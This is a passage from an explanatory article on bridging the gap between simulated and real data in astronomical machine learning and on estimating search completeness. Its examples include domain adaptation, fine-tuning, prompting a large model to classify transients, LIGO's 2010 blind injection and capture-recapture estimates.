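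The networks' agreement on the real data is weaker evidence after the repair than it would have been before. The team chose the penalty strength at which disagreement dropped, so the networks were bound to pass that test. Too strong a penalty also produces agreement, because all the networks then ignore the data and return the prior. The estimate of 0.32 for $\Omega_m$ gives some reason to worry about this, since it is close to 0.30, the middle of the prior range. However, the estimate did not move when the team repeated the analysis with a narrower range centred on 0.25, which is good evidence against a pull towards the centre.

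The repair makes the simulator harder to improve. The transformed numbers no longer correspond to clustering at particular scales, so it is hard to tell which part of the simulation was wrong.

### Measuring a population from an impure sample

Lens catalogues will be much less pure than the DES supernova sample. Suppose an astronomer uses the Euclid networks' list, with its purity of 74 percent, to measure the average Einstein radius, and suppose (these radii are invented) that real lenses average 1.0 arcseconds while the false candidates seem to average 1.6. The list as a whole then gives

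$$0.74 \times 1.0 + 0.26 \times 1.6 \approx 1.16$$

With 6,000 candidates and a spread of 0.5 arcseconds, the statistical error would be less than 0.01 arcseconds, so the bias is many times larger than the stated uncertainty. A larger list of the same purity would reduce the stated uncertainty but not the bias.

A mixture model with one term for real candidates and one for false ones, as in BEAMS, can remove the bias, given a probability for each candidate and a distribution for the false ones. Lens searches can estimate that distribution from thousands of real images that experts have rejected, whereas DES had to simulate most of its contaminants. The probabilities are harder to get right. If the astronomer in the example knows the average for false candidates but believes the purity is 85 percent when it is actually 74 percent, the corrected average is 1.08, and half of the bias remains.

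Simulation-based inference has a version of the same problem. If a network learns to estimate the properties of a lens population from simulated catalogues that contain only lenses, its simulator is misspecified, because the real catalogue also contains spirals and chance alignments. The simulated catalogues also need false candidates, in the right proportion and with the right appearance. Teams usually estimate that proportion by treating expert grades as the truth, so if the experts tend to be too generous or too strict, the measurement will be biased too.

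## Methods for narrowing the gap between simulated and real data

Most of the failures described so far began with training data that differed from real observations. Astronomers have four main remedies, which they often combine.

| Remedy | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better simulations | Measurements of the instrument and the sky | The training examples | A more realistic or more varied training set |
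| Fine-tuning | A trained network and some labelled real examples | The network's weights | A network adjusted to the labelled sample |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled simulations and unlabelled real data | The features that the network extracts | A network with similar features for both kinds of data |
| Prompting a general model | Written instructions and a handful of labelled real examples | Only the prompt | Labels with written explanations |

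### More realistic and more varied simulations

The J-PAS survey in Spain observes the sky through 54 narrow colour filters, so each object's measurements form a coarse spectrum. López-Cano, Abramo and colleagues (2026, *J-PAS*) built a classifier for stars, galaxies and quasars, which are galaxy cores lit by matter falling into a black hole. They split the quasars into two classes, below and above a redshift of 2.1.

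The simulated J-PAS examples were about as realistic as such examples get. The researchers started from real spectra taken by another project, DESI, and calculated how much light each J-PAS filter would let through. They then scaled the result to the object's measured brightness and added noise at the level found in J-PAS data. This gave about 1.5 million labelled examples without anyone modelling a star or a quasar from scratch.

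A network trained on these examples still mistook 9.2 percent of real stars for high-redshift quasars, compared with 1.2 percent of simulated stars. The simulated measurements closely matched the real ones overall, with small discrepancies in particular filters. Some real objects also lacked measurements in some filters, and the simulations didn't reproduce this.

If nobody can find the remaining discrepancy, more varied training data may help, as it did for the Dark Energy Survey's supernova classifier. *Machine learning the gap between real and simulated nebulae* (2025) reports that adding noise to simulated clouds of glowing gas also made a classifier more accurate on real ones. Noise makes it harder for a network to rely on fine details that the simulator may get wrong.

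Another option is to alter real examples. Most labelled supernovae are bright and nearby, so *Photometric classification of supernovae detected by the Zwicky Transient Facility* (2026) describes making them look more distant by dimming their light curves and increasing the noise to match. The method leaves out the stretching of time that comes with a higher redshift, but it raises redshift by at most 0.1, so the omission changes durations by less than about 10 percent.

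Sometimes simulations are already realistic enough to train a network that works on real data. *Photo-zSNthesis* (2023) trained a network on simulations to estimate the redshifts of Type Ia supernovae from their light curves, then tested it on 5,274 simulated and 489 real supernovae from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). The network performed only slightly worse on the real ones, and the average error in each redshift range stayed below 0.02. Type Ia supernovae are unusually uniform and well studied, which probably makes them easier to simulate than most of what a survey detects.

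### Fine-tuning on real labels

Fine-tuning means further training an existing network on labelled examples from the data of interest. Developers usually take much smaller training steps than in the first round, or freeze some layers, so that a small new sample doesn't erase what the network learned from the large one. *The PAU Survey* (2020) describes an early use in astronomy, in which a network was trained first on simulated galaxies and then on real ones.

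The main benefit of pretraining on simulations is that a model needs fewer real labels. According to *Transfer Learning for Transient Classification* (2025), a network first trained on simulated light curves needed a quarter as many real ones as a network trained from scratch to reach the same performance. With 5 percent as many, it reached 90 percent of that performance.

Gupta, Muthukrishna and Audenaert (2025), in *Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series*, trained a network on 151,468 simulated light curves, then froze it and trained a small new final stage on 512 real objects. This gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, averaged over three supernova types. Training from scratch gave 0.64 with the same 512 objects and 0.85 with all the real labels available.

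Even after fine-tuning, the networks did worse on real data than on simulations. For redshift estimates, the best R-squared (the share of the variation in redshift that the estimates account for) was 0.58 on simulated light curves and 0.43 on real ones. The simulations' lack of realism may not explain all of this difference. R-squared depends on how widely the redshifts in the test sample are spread, and the real supernovae were mostly nearby. The task also had 10,000 simulated objects but only 3,747 real ones.

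The J-PAS team had about 15,000 labelled real objects for training. They froze the last part of the network, which sets the boundaries between classes, and retrained the earlier part so that real objects would fall on the right side of those boundaries. López-Cano and colleagues call this semi-supervised domain adaptation, but the retraining uses only labelled real objects, so it is fine-tuning in the sense used here. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and completeness, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the four classes.

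| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 for high-redshift quasars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations only | 91.7% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Real objects only | 95.0% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Simulations, then real objects | 95.2% | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The simulations helped a lot with high-redshift quasars, but the last two rows have nearly the same accuracy because these quasars make up less than 2 percent of the sample. Fine-tuning also cut the share of real stars mistaken for high-redshift quasars from 9.2 to 0.9 percent, though it reduced completeness for the quasars by about 6 percent. The training and test objects all had DESI spectra, so these figures may not hold for the kinds of object that DESI doesn't select.

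A network can also be pretrained on real data from another telescope. Pranshu, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer learning for transient search with small-field optical survey telescopes*, needed a real/bogus classifier for the International Liquid Mirror Telescope in India, which always points straight up and sees a narrow field. They had 747 labelled detections, some of them rotated copies. They trained a network on 12,681 detections from the Zwicky Transient Facility, then resampled their own images to the same pixel scale and continued training on them at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

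They tested the result on 269 real sources and 334 artefacts from a different observing season:

| Network | Accuracy | Real sources missed | Artefacts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwicky data only | 91.5% | 45 | 6 |
| New telescope's data only | 90.5% | 22 | 35 |
| Zwicky data, then new telescope's | 97.3% | 5 | 11 |

The 97.3 percent figure came from one good training run. Over 20 runs, the average was 95.6 percent with transfer and 91.8 percent without, so the typical gain is about 4 percentage points instead of 7. The real sources in this test were asteroids and variable stars, because the season had produced no supernovae in visible galaxies. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the network finds supernovae, which are among the survey's main targets.

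Fine-tuning adjusts a network to the labelled sample, which may differ from the survey as a whole. Soriano, Saikrishnan and Seenivasan (2024), in *Using different sources of ground truths and transfer learning*, trained a redshift estimator on a broad sample of galaxies with approximate redshifts, then refined it on a narrower sample with precise redshifts from spectra. The bias fell by a factor of about five on the narrower sample, but both the bias and the typical error grew on the broad sample, which is more like what a camera detects.

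### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation, in its most common form, needs no real labels. It treats a network as two parts. The first part, $\phi$, turns an input into features, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, and the second part turns the features into a class. If simulated and real data produce features in different regions, the second part will receive real inputs unlike any it trained on. Domain adaptation adds a penalty for that difference:

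$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, d\big(\phi(x_{\text{sim}}),\, \phi(x_{\text{real}})\big)$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ uses simulated examples and their labels. The distance $d$ measures how far apart the distributions of simulated and real features are, without using labels. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between classification performance and reducing this distance.

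One common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a measure of similarity between two sets of features, for example $k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(s,s')} + \overline{k(r,r')} - 2\,\overline{k(s,r)}$$

where the bars are averages over random pairs, $s$ and $s'$ are features of simulated examples and $r$ and $r'$ are features of real ones. If both sets have the same distribution, pairs across the sets are as similar as pairs within them, and the terms cancel. If every simulated example sat at one point and every real one at another point a distance $\sigma$ away, the result would be $1 + 1 - 2e^{-1/2} \approx 0.79$.

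The adversarial variant replaces the formula with a second network, the domain classifier, which predicts from the features whether they came from a simulation or from real data. Training adjusts the domain classifier to reduce its errors and $\phi$ to increase them. When the domain classifier can do no better than guess, the simulated and real features are aligned as far as it can detect. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, warn that adversarial training can be unstable and adds settings to tune.

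Adaptation can greatly improve accuracy on real data. In *From Simulations to Surveys*, Brauer, Dash and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify galaxies as elliptical, spiral or irregular, using images of 3,232 galaxies from the TNG50 simulation of galaxy formation, and tested the networks on 6,416 real SDSS galaxies labelled by volunteers. Without adaptation, accuracy was 46.8 percent and macro-F1 was 0.298. The best adapted version reached 87.3 percent and 0.626. It used distances based on optimal transport, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of features into the other, with an extra penalty for the worst-matched examples. An adversarial version reached 86.5 percent accuracy. Before adaptation, a classifier could tell simulated features from real ones perfectly (an area under the ROC curve of 1.00), and afterwards it did little better than chance (0.51).

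The 87.3 percent accuracy is higher than a user should expect, because it comes from the best point in training, which nobody could have identified without the real labels. Brauer and colleagues also kept only galaxies on which the volunteers' votes were clear. The macro-F1 of 0.626 means that the model still did badly on at least one of the three classes. If two classes scored 0.85, the third would score 0.18. Irregular galaxies are the rarest class, and the team lists them as a priority for improvement.

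For the nebulae, adversarial adaptation and added noise together improved accuracy on real data by 23 percent. Gupta and colleagues found that alignment helped only when labels were missing. They aligned features from simulated Zwicky Transient Facility and Rubin LSST data, trained a redshift estimator on the Zwicky labels alone and applied it to the LSST light curves. Adversarial alignment cut the mean squared error from 0.104 to 0.074, about the same error as training directly on LSST labels. When they fine-tuned the same networks on real Zwicky supernovae, the adversarially aligned network did worse than the one without alignment, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 against 0.91.

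### Why alignment can fail unnoticed

Learning theory gives an upper limit on the error rate in real data. Leaving out a term for finite sample size, it is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{sim}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \varepsilon^*$$

The first term is the error rate on simulations and the second is the distance between the two feature distributions. Domain adaptation reduces both. The last term, $\varepsilon^*$, is the smallest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on simulated and real data using those features. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that nobody can calculate $\varepsilon^*$ without labels for real data, and that changing the features can make it larger.

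Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an extreme example in which each input is a single number. Simulated inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are labelled positive if they are above −0.5. Real inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are labelled positive if they are below 1.5. Labelling every input between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive, and all others as negative, classifies both the simulated and the real data perfectly.

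Suppose $\phi$ adds 1 to the simulated inputs and subtracts 1 from the real ones. Both sets then cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so the alignment is perfect. But the simulated positives fill the upper half of the range and the real positives fill the lower half. A classifier that is right about every simulated example is therefore wrong about every real one, even though everything a developer can measure without real labels is ideal.

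### When class proportions differ

Alignment also causes errors in a more ordinary situation. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of simulated supernovae and artefacts, while nine in ten real detections are artefacts:

| | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Supernovae | 500 | 100 |
| Artefacts | 500 | 900 |

Suppose also that, before any adaptation, the network's features separate the classes perfectly in both sets, with supernovae in one region and artefacts in another. Half of the simulated examples are in the supernova region, but only a tenth of the real ones are, so the feature distributions differ and the penalty is greater than zero.

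To remove the penalty, $\phi$ has to place 500 real detections in the supernova region. Only 100 real detections are supernovae, so at least 400 of the 500 are artefacts. The classifier is still perfect on simulations, but it now accepts all 500. Purity falls from 100 percent to at most 20 percent, and at least 40 percent of all decisions on real data are wrong.

The same argument works for any two-class problem. With fully aligned features, a classifier accepts the same fraction $q$ of simulated and real examples. If the true fractions of positives are $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ and $\pi_{\text{real}}$, the error rates are at least $|q-\pi_{\text{sim}}|$ and $|q-\pi_{\text{real}}|$, so

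$$\varepsilon_{\text{sim}} + \varepsilon_{\text{real}} \ge |\pi_{\text{sim}} - \pi_{\text{real}}|$$

Zhao and colleagues proved a looser limit that also applies when features are only partly aligned. In this example, it gives about 7 percent instead of 40. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ.

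Feature alignment works worst in searches for rare events. The UNIONS lens finder trained on equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses, so fully aligning its features with those of the survey would have made it accept about half of the seven million sources as lenses.

In practice $\lambda$ is finite and alignment is partial, so adaptation may help at first and then do harm. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they adapted networks between collections of handwritten and photographed digits that differed in how common each digit was. Accuracy on the new collection rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the original training data kept rising. A developer without labels for the new collection would not have known when to stop.

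One method is to weight the simulated examples so that their class proportions match the real ones. This requires an estimate of the real proportions, but the proportion of a rare class is often one of the things the survey is supposed to measure.

Elsemüller and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested alignment on networks that estimate parameters, using several kinds of simulator error. Alignment helped when the real data contained noise or other effects that the simulator lacked. It could fail when the simulator drew its parameters from the wrong range, because aligning the features then hides the evidence that the real values lie elsewhere. A larger $\lambda$ helps more with the first kind of error but does more harm with the second, so choosing it well requires knowing which kind the simulator has.

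Alignment is safer between two sets of observations that should contain similar objects. *The Domain Adaptation problem in photometric redshift estimation* (2025) describes a redshift estimator for a survey of several patches of sky, only one of which had extensive labels. Observing conditions varied between patches, and the network performed poorly outside the labelled one until its developers added adversarial adaptation. Two large patches of sky contain similar mixes of galaxies down to the same brightness limit, so matching their features shouldn't force many errors.

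### A class missing from the simulations

Suppose the simulations again contain 500 supernovae and 500 artefacts, but the real data contain 450 supernovae, 450 artefacts and 100 kilonovae, which nobody simulated. Before alignment, the kilonovae may fall in a region of their own with no simulated examples. The classifier will still mislabel them, but a check for outliers could find them.

After full alignment, every real detection lies in a region that also contains simulated ones. The kilonovae must therefore be shifted into the supernova or artefact region, and the distributions match exactly when 50 go to each. The classifier then labels half of them supernovae and half artefacts, as confidently as it labels anything else, and the outlier check no longer finds them.

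Aligning the features of simulated and observed data would not have reliably fixed Rubin's first real/bogus network, whose training data lacked injected variable stars. Half of the simulated examples belonged to the "real" class, so alignment would have pushed many observed detections into that class, but the objective would not have favoured variable stars over artefacts.

### Fifteen examples and a general model

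Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025), in *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, classified detections from three astronomical surveys as real or bogus without using simulations or training a network. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, about a page of instructions and 15 examples from each survey. Each example consisted of the new, reference and difference images, with an astronomer's description and label. The model then classified about 7,200 other detections and explained each decision in words.

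| Survey | Completeness | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 94.5% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| MeerLICHT | 98.7% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| Pan-STARRS | 93.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% |

Average accuracy is about 93 percent, while specialised networks commonly exceed 98 percent. Most of the benefit came from the first few examples. On MeerLICHT, accuracy was half a percentage point lower with 12 examples than with 15, 1.4 points lower with 6, and 6.9 points lower with 3.

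Roughly half of the test detections were real, so the measured purity is higher than it would be in a raw stream. The false positive rates inferred from the published figures are about 10 percent for ATLAS, 11 percent for MeerLICHT and 5 percent for Pan-STARRS. If there are ten artefacts for every real source, as there may be at Rubin, Bayes' rule gives a purity of about 48 percent for ATLAS and MeerLICHT and 66 percent for Pan-STARRS.

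Written instructions can cover a class that nobody can simulate, because an astronomer can add a sentence and an example to the prompt, though only if somebody has thought of the class. The MeerLICHT prompt covers variable stars by stating that a source may brighten or fade between the two images and by including three variable stars among its 15 examples.

The model also rated how well each of its explanations fitted the images, and answers with low ratings tended to be wrong. Stoppa and colleagues added some of these difficult cases to the prompt and raised accuracy on MeerLICHT from 93.4 to 96.7 percent. They chose the extra examples using results on the same dataset, so part of the gain may not carry over to new data.

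Speed and cost were obstacles to using it on a full alert stream. Each answer took several seconds, and Stoppa and colleagues estimated that processing 10 million alerts a night could cost thousands of dollars. They suggest having a fast network make the first selection.

The model can also change without notice. When the team repeated the MeerLICHT test six months later under the same model name, accuracy was 96.2 percent because Google had updated the weights. This update improved the results, but it could have made them worse. A team that relies on a commercial model therefore needs to keep a labelled test set and regularly rerun the model on it.

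### The real labels that are still necessary

Showing that adaptation worked requires labelled real examples that were not used in training, because no quantity calculated from simulations and unlabelled data can show it. These examples must also be separate from any labels used to choose $\lambda$, when to stop training, or the examples in a prompt. Otherwise the result will be too favourable, as it was for the galaxy shapes.

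Thirty labelled examples are enough to reveal a severe failure in a known class. If Rubin's first network had accepted 98 percent of variable stars, as its test score suggested, it would probably have rejected at most one of 30, but at its actual rate it would have rejected about 29.

Finding classes that nobody has thought of requires a random sample of real detections, labelled without regard to the network's score. The sample also gives the class proportions. It has to include faint objects, which rarely have spectra, so people usually have to label the sample by eye.

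The size of the sample depends on prevalence. To measure a completeness of about 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a team needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 250$$

real events. If one detection in ten is real, that means labelling 2,500 random detections, which takes one person three and a half hours at five seconds each. If one in 10,000 is real, it means 2.5 million detections and about 3,500 hours.

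## Measuring how many real events a search misses

A search's list of candidates doesn't include the events it missed, so astronomers have to estimate their number indirectly. They can add artificial signals to the data and count how many the search finds, add a signal without telling the analysts, inspect a sample of what the search rejected, or compare two searches of the same sky. Each method relies on an assumption about the missed events, and a wrong assumption can make a search that misses many events look nearly complete.

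### Injection and recovery

An audit by injection has five steps:

1. Choose the properties that affect whether the search finds an event, such as its brightness and its distance from the nearest galaxy. Divide each property into ranges, so that the combinations form a grid.
2. Add many signals from every cell of the grid to real data, at random times and positions.
3. Run the complete search on the altered data, with the same software, settings and thresholds as before. If people normally vet the candidates, they should also vet the injected ones, without knowing which they are.
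4. In each cell, divide the number of recovered signals by the number injected. These fractions are the selection function.
5. Weight each real detection by one over the recovery fraction $p$ of its cell, and add up the weights:

$$\hat{N} = \sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If the search recovers a quarter of the injected signals in a cell, each real detection there represents four events. The Kepler space telescope team used injections similarly in its search for planets.

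Here is an invented supernova search with a grid of only three cells:

| Brightness | Injected | Recovered | Recovery fraction | Real detections | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 190 | 200 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 240 | 400 |
| Faint | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 40 | 800 |

The search found 470 of an estimated 1,400 supernovae, a completeness of 34 percent. Dividing 470 by the overall recovery rate for injections, 53 percent, would give only about 880 supernovae. That figure is too low because the injections were spread evenly over the three cells, whereas most real supernovae are faint.

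Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the bottom row. When a search finds one event in twenty, chance variation in how many it finds produces an error of about 120 in the estimated 800. The recovery fraction is also uncertain by 14 percent because it is based on only fifty recoveries, which adds an error of about 110. Injecting ten times as many faint signals would cut the second error to about 35 but leave the first unchanged. If the search can't find a certain kind of event at all, the formula counts none of them, because there are no detections to weight.

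The method assumes that real events are as easy to find as injected ones in the same cell. Suppose the sky also contains 1,000 supernovae of medium brightness in the bright cores of galaxies, where nobody injected any signals. The search finds only 5 percent of them, or 50. Each gets the weight for medium brightness, 1/0.6, so together they add 83 to the estimate. The true total is now 2,400 and the estimate is 1,483. Injecting more signals outside the bright cores would reduce the estimate's statistical uncertainty but would not correct this error. Rubin's first real/bogus network had the same problem, with a completeness of 98 percent on injected sources and 3.5 percent on variable stars.

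The choice of injections changed the answer in a real gravitational-wave search. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) searched data from the LIGO detectors and the Virgo detector in Italy, recorded in 2009 and 2010. They added simulated mergers to the data with random distances, sky positions and orientations, and used the fraction recovered at each distance to calculate the search's effective volume $V$. They found no real mergers. In simplified form, if events occur at a rate $R$, a search of volume $V$ for a time $T$ should find $RVT$ of them, and the chance of finding none is $e^{-RVT}$. That chance falls to 10 percent when $RVT$ is 2.3, so the 90 percent upper limit on the rate is $2.3/VT$.

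The search compared the data only with signals from non-spinning objects, but real black holes can spin. The team therefore computed the limits for systems with black holes twice, with and without spin in the injections. The limits were about 16 percent weaker with spin. Injecting only non-spinning black holes would have overstated how well the search could detect spinning ones.

The team also allowed for a 14 percent error in the search's range because the detectors' calibration was uncertain. A range 14 percent too long makes the estimated search volume 48 percent too large. Software injections can't remove this error, because whoever adds them has to assume how the detector would respond to a real wave.

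### The blind injection of 2010

LIGO can also inject signals into the instrument itself. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how actuators move the detector's mirrors as a passing wave would, so the signal goes through the control system, the recording equipment and all the analysis software. The operators normally mark these hardware injections in the data, but in a blind injection they leave the signal unmarked and don't tell the analysts.

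In autumn 2009, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations agreed to let a handful of members secretly add signals during the coming observations. The number of signals could be zero. Everyone else promised not to open the data channels that would contain traces of the injections. The details went into a sealed envelope. The exercise was serious because the collaborations would submit their finished paper as it stood if the envelope turned out to be empty (Katsavounidis, 2021, *LIGO-Virgo "firedrills"*).

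On 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Jonah Kanner, a graduate student on call, at 2:40 in the morning. Kanner and Alan Weinstein, another LIGO physicist, tell the story in the Nautilus article *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. The data showed a strong signal that rose in pitch, as expected from two merging objects. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour and then sent the signal's estimated position to robotic telescopes, which found no matching flash of light.

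The collaborations spent the next six months trying to explain the signal away. They calculated that noise would produce an event this strong about once in 7,000 years. They checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other monitors for a disturbance that could have reached both LIGO sites. They removed from the data a loud glitch that had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the merger and repeated the analysis, but the signal remained. Hundreds of members argued over the paper, including its title, which could claim a "detection" or only "evidence".

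A separate detection committee then reviewed the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 members met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, they voted unanimously that the evidence was strong enough to announce a first detection. The director of the LIGO Laboratory then opened the envelope and told them that the signal was an injection.

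The exercise continued past the list of ranked events, where a software test would have ended, to the telescope alerts, the search for instrumental causes and the decision to publish. Kanner and Weinstein write that before 2011 it was not clear that any amount of evidence would convince the collaborations. They also think the possibility of a fake reduced bias, because members who thought the detectors too weak to find anything had to take the signal seriously, while those who hoped for a discovery had reason to be careful. When LIGO recorded its first real signal in September 2015, the collaborations reused the checklist and committee structure from the exercise.

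The exercise was also the first realistic test of the programs that estimate a signal's source, according to *Big Dig*, an account by a co-chair of the group that reviewed those estimates. The analysts had inferred two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the injection team had meant to simulate a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The mismatch came from the injection software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. The analysts recovered the right values once they allowed for these mistakes, so teams that plant signals to test a search also need to check the signals themselves.

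An earlier exercise, in 2007, revealed a procedural problem. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo*, report that the hidden merger signal arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. A data-quality rule excluded that period at Livingston, so the merger didn't appear as a significant event in the main list. The analysts had planned to search the excluded periods too, but the organisers revealed the injection first. When the analysts did search them, the signal passed all their tests. The paper's limits on merger rates count only the time left after such exclusions, so a test using software injections into that time would not have counted this event as a miss.

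Testing a search with one hidden signal reveals almost nothing about its completeness, the fraction $c$ of all signals that it finds. The search finds a single hidden signal with probability $c$, so one success rules out only a completeness below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show that completeness is above 95 percent, the search would have to find 59 hidden signals out of 59, which is not feasible at six months each. Katsavounidis writes that blind injection exercises delayed publications and took up a lot of people's time, and that the possibility of a fake can make analysts less willing to search. The talk suggests limiting blind injections to a short period fixed in advance and revealing the answer sooner. Organisers could also add the secret signals in software, which is easier but no longer tests the instrument.

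### Inspecting rejected items

Injection can only test for events that somebody knows how to imitate, but a random sample of rejected items can contain any kind of event.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the rejected items are real events. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen items include none of them is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

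If inspectors check $n$ randomly chosen rejected items and find no real events, the 95 percent upper limit on $q$, the fraction of rejected items that are real, is about $3/n$. If $q$ were larger, they would have found at least one event more than 95 percent of the time. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 rejected items are real, they need to inspect 30,000 items and find no real events, which takes one person about 42 hours at five seconds per item. If they find one event, the limit rises to $4.7/n$, and they need about 47,000 items to show the same thing.

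When a search finds nothing, the upper limit depends strongly on the confidence level. In the UNIONS lens search, Acevedo Barroso and colleagues gave 68 percent upper limits for the brightness ranges in which they found no lenses. The 95 percent limits would have been about 2.6 times higher.

Even a small fraction of the rejected items can be a large number of real events. If a search accepts 100 real events and rejects a million items, an upper limit of 1 real event per 10,000 rejected items allows up to 100 missed events, so completeness could be as low as 50 percent. To show that completeness is at least 90 percent, the inspectors would have to check roughly a quarter of the million items and find no real events.

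The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every real event they see. If they recognise only 60 percent, the limit becomes $3/(0.6n)$, and the required sample grows from 30,000 to 50,000. An auditor can measure this percentage by mixing known events into the sample without telling the inspectors.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Most rejected items have very low scores, and if the classifier is any good, few of these are real. Inspectors will usually find more missed events per hour among the items that just failed to reach the threshold. They can divide the rejected items into groups by score and inspect a larger share of the high-scoring groups. If they inspect $n_h$ of the $N_h$ items in group $h$ and find $k_h$ real events, the estimated number of missed events is

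$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\,k_h$$

The numbers below are invented. The third column shows the true number of missed events, which the inspectors don't know.

| Score | Rejected items | Missed events | Inspected | Typical finds | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 45 | 2,000 | 1 | 45 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 9 | 4,000 | 0 | 225 |

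These finds give an estimate of $10 \times 10 + 1 \times 45 = 145$, close to the true total of 154. Without the weights, scaling up from 11 events in 7,000 items to a million items would give about 1,570. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 70. A simple random sample would need 30,000 inspections to reach the same standard error, so grouping by score cuts the number of inspections by about three-quarters.

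Inspecting fewer items leaves more uncertainty about the lowest-scoring group. If inspectors find no real events among 4,000 items from that group, up to $3/4{,}000$ of its 900,000 items could still be real, or 675 events. The simple random sample would include about 27,000 items from the group, and finding no real events among them would lower the limit to 100. The standard error of 70 holds only if real events with very low scores are rare. If the classifier confidently rejects a whole class of real events, most of the missed events may be in the group that the inspectors sampled least. To limit misses in that group to 1 in 10,000 items, they still need to inspect about 30,000 items from it.

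The Euclid team used a similar design in the 50 square degrees where it tested the five networks for its 2026 lens search. The networks scored 1,384,127 objects there (Vincken, Lines and colleagues, 2026, *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Learning machine learning*). Volunteers inspected 5,500 of each network's top 12,000 objects: all of the top 2,000, half of those ranked between 2,000 and 6,000, and a quarter of those between 6,000 and 12,000. They also inspected about 30,000 objects chosen at random.

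To estimate the total number of lenses from such a sample, an analyst would weight each lens by the inverse of its chance of inspection. A lens that one network ranked 5,000th and no other network ranked in its top 12,000 had a 50 percent chance, so it counts twice. If a second network ranked it 8,000th, and the draws were independent, the chance was $1 - 0.5 \times 0.75 = 62.5$ percent and it counts 1.6 times. (Both figures ignore the small extra chance from the random sample.) A lens outside every network's top 12,000 could enter only through the random sample, so it would count about 46 times.

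Vincken and colleagues compared the networks with the 627 grade A and B entries that the experts had confirmed, without weighting them. These entries cover 500 distinct lenses, because some lenses appear in more than one image. The five top-10,000 lists together contained 623 of the 627 entries. But the same rankings had determined most of what people inspected, so this doesn't mean the networks found 99 percent of all lenses.

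### Comparing two searches

Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two searches of the same sky can be compared in the same way. Suppose search A finds 400 events, search B finds 300, and 200 events are on both lists. A found 200 of B's 300, so if B's events are a fair sample of all events, A's completeness is two-thirds. The total is then 400 divided by two-thirds, or 600. In general,

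$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_{AB}}$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of events that both searches found. The two lists contain 500 different events, so both searches missed about 100. Nobody has to simulate an event or inspect rejected items.

Astronomers have used methods like this for more than 50 years (Akopian, 2018, *Review on the astronomical estimators of number of flare stars*). Flare stars brighten suddenly and unpredictably, so repeated observations can take the place of a second search. If astronomers have seen $n_1$ stars flare once and $n_2$ flare twice, and all the stars flare equally often, about $n_1^2/(2n_2)$ more have yet to be seen flaring. With 60 stars seen once and 20 seen twice, the estimate is 90. Statisticians call this formula the Chao estimator, but Akopian points out that it first appeared in astronomy.

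In *Empirical completeness assessment of the Gaia DR2, Pan-STARRS 1 and ASAS-SN-II* (2020), Mateu, Holl and colleagues applied the overlap method to three catalogues of RR Lyrae stars. For Pan-STARRS 1, away from the plane of the Milky Way, they estimated a completeness of 91 percent for one type of these stars and 82 percent for another. The catalogue's developers had arrived at 92 and 79 percent. This close agreement suggests the method works well for catalogues made with different telescopes and software.

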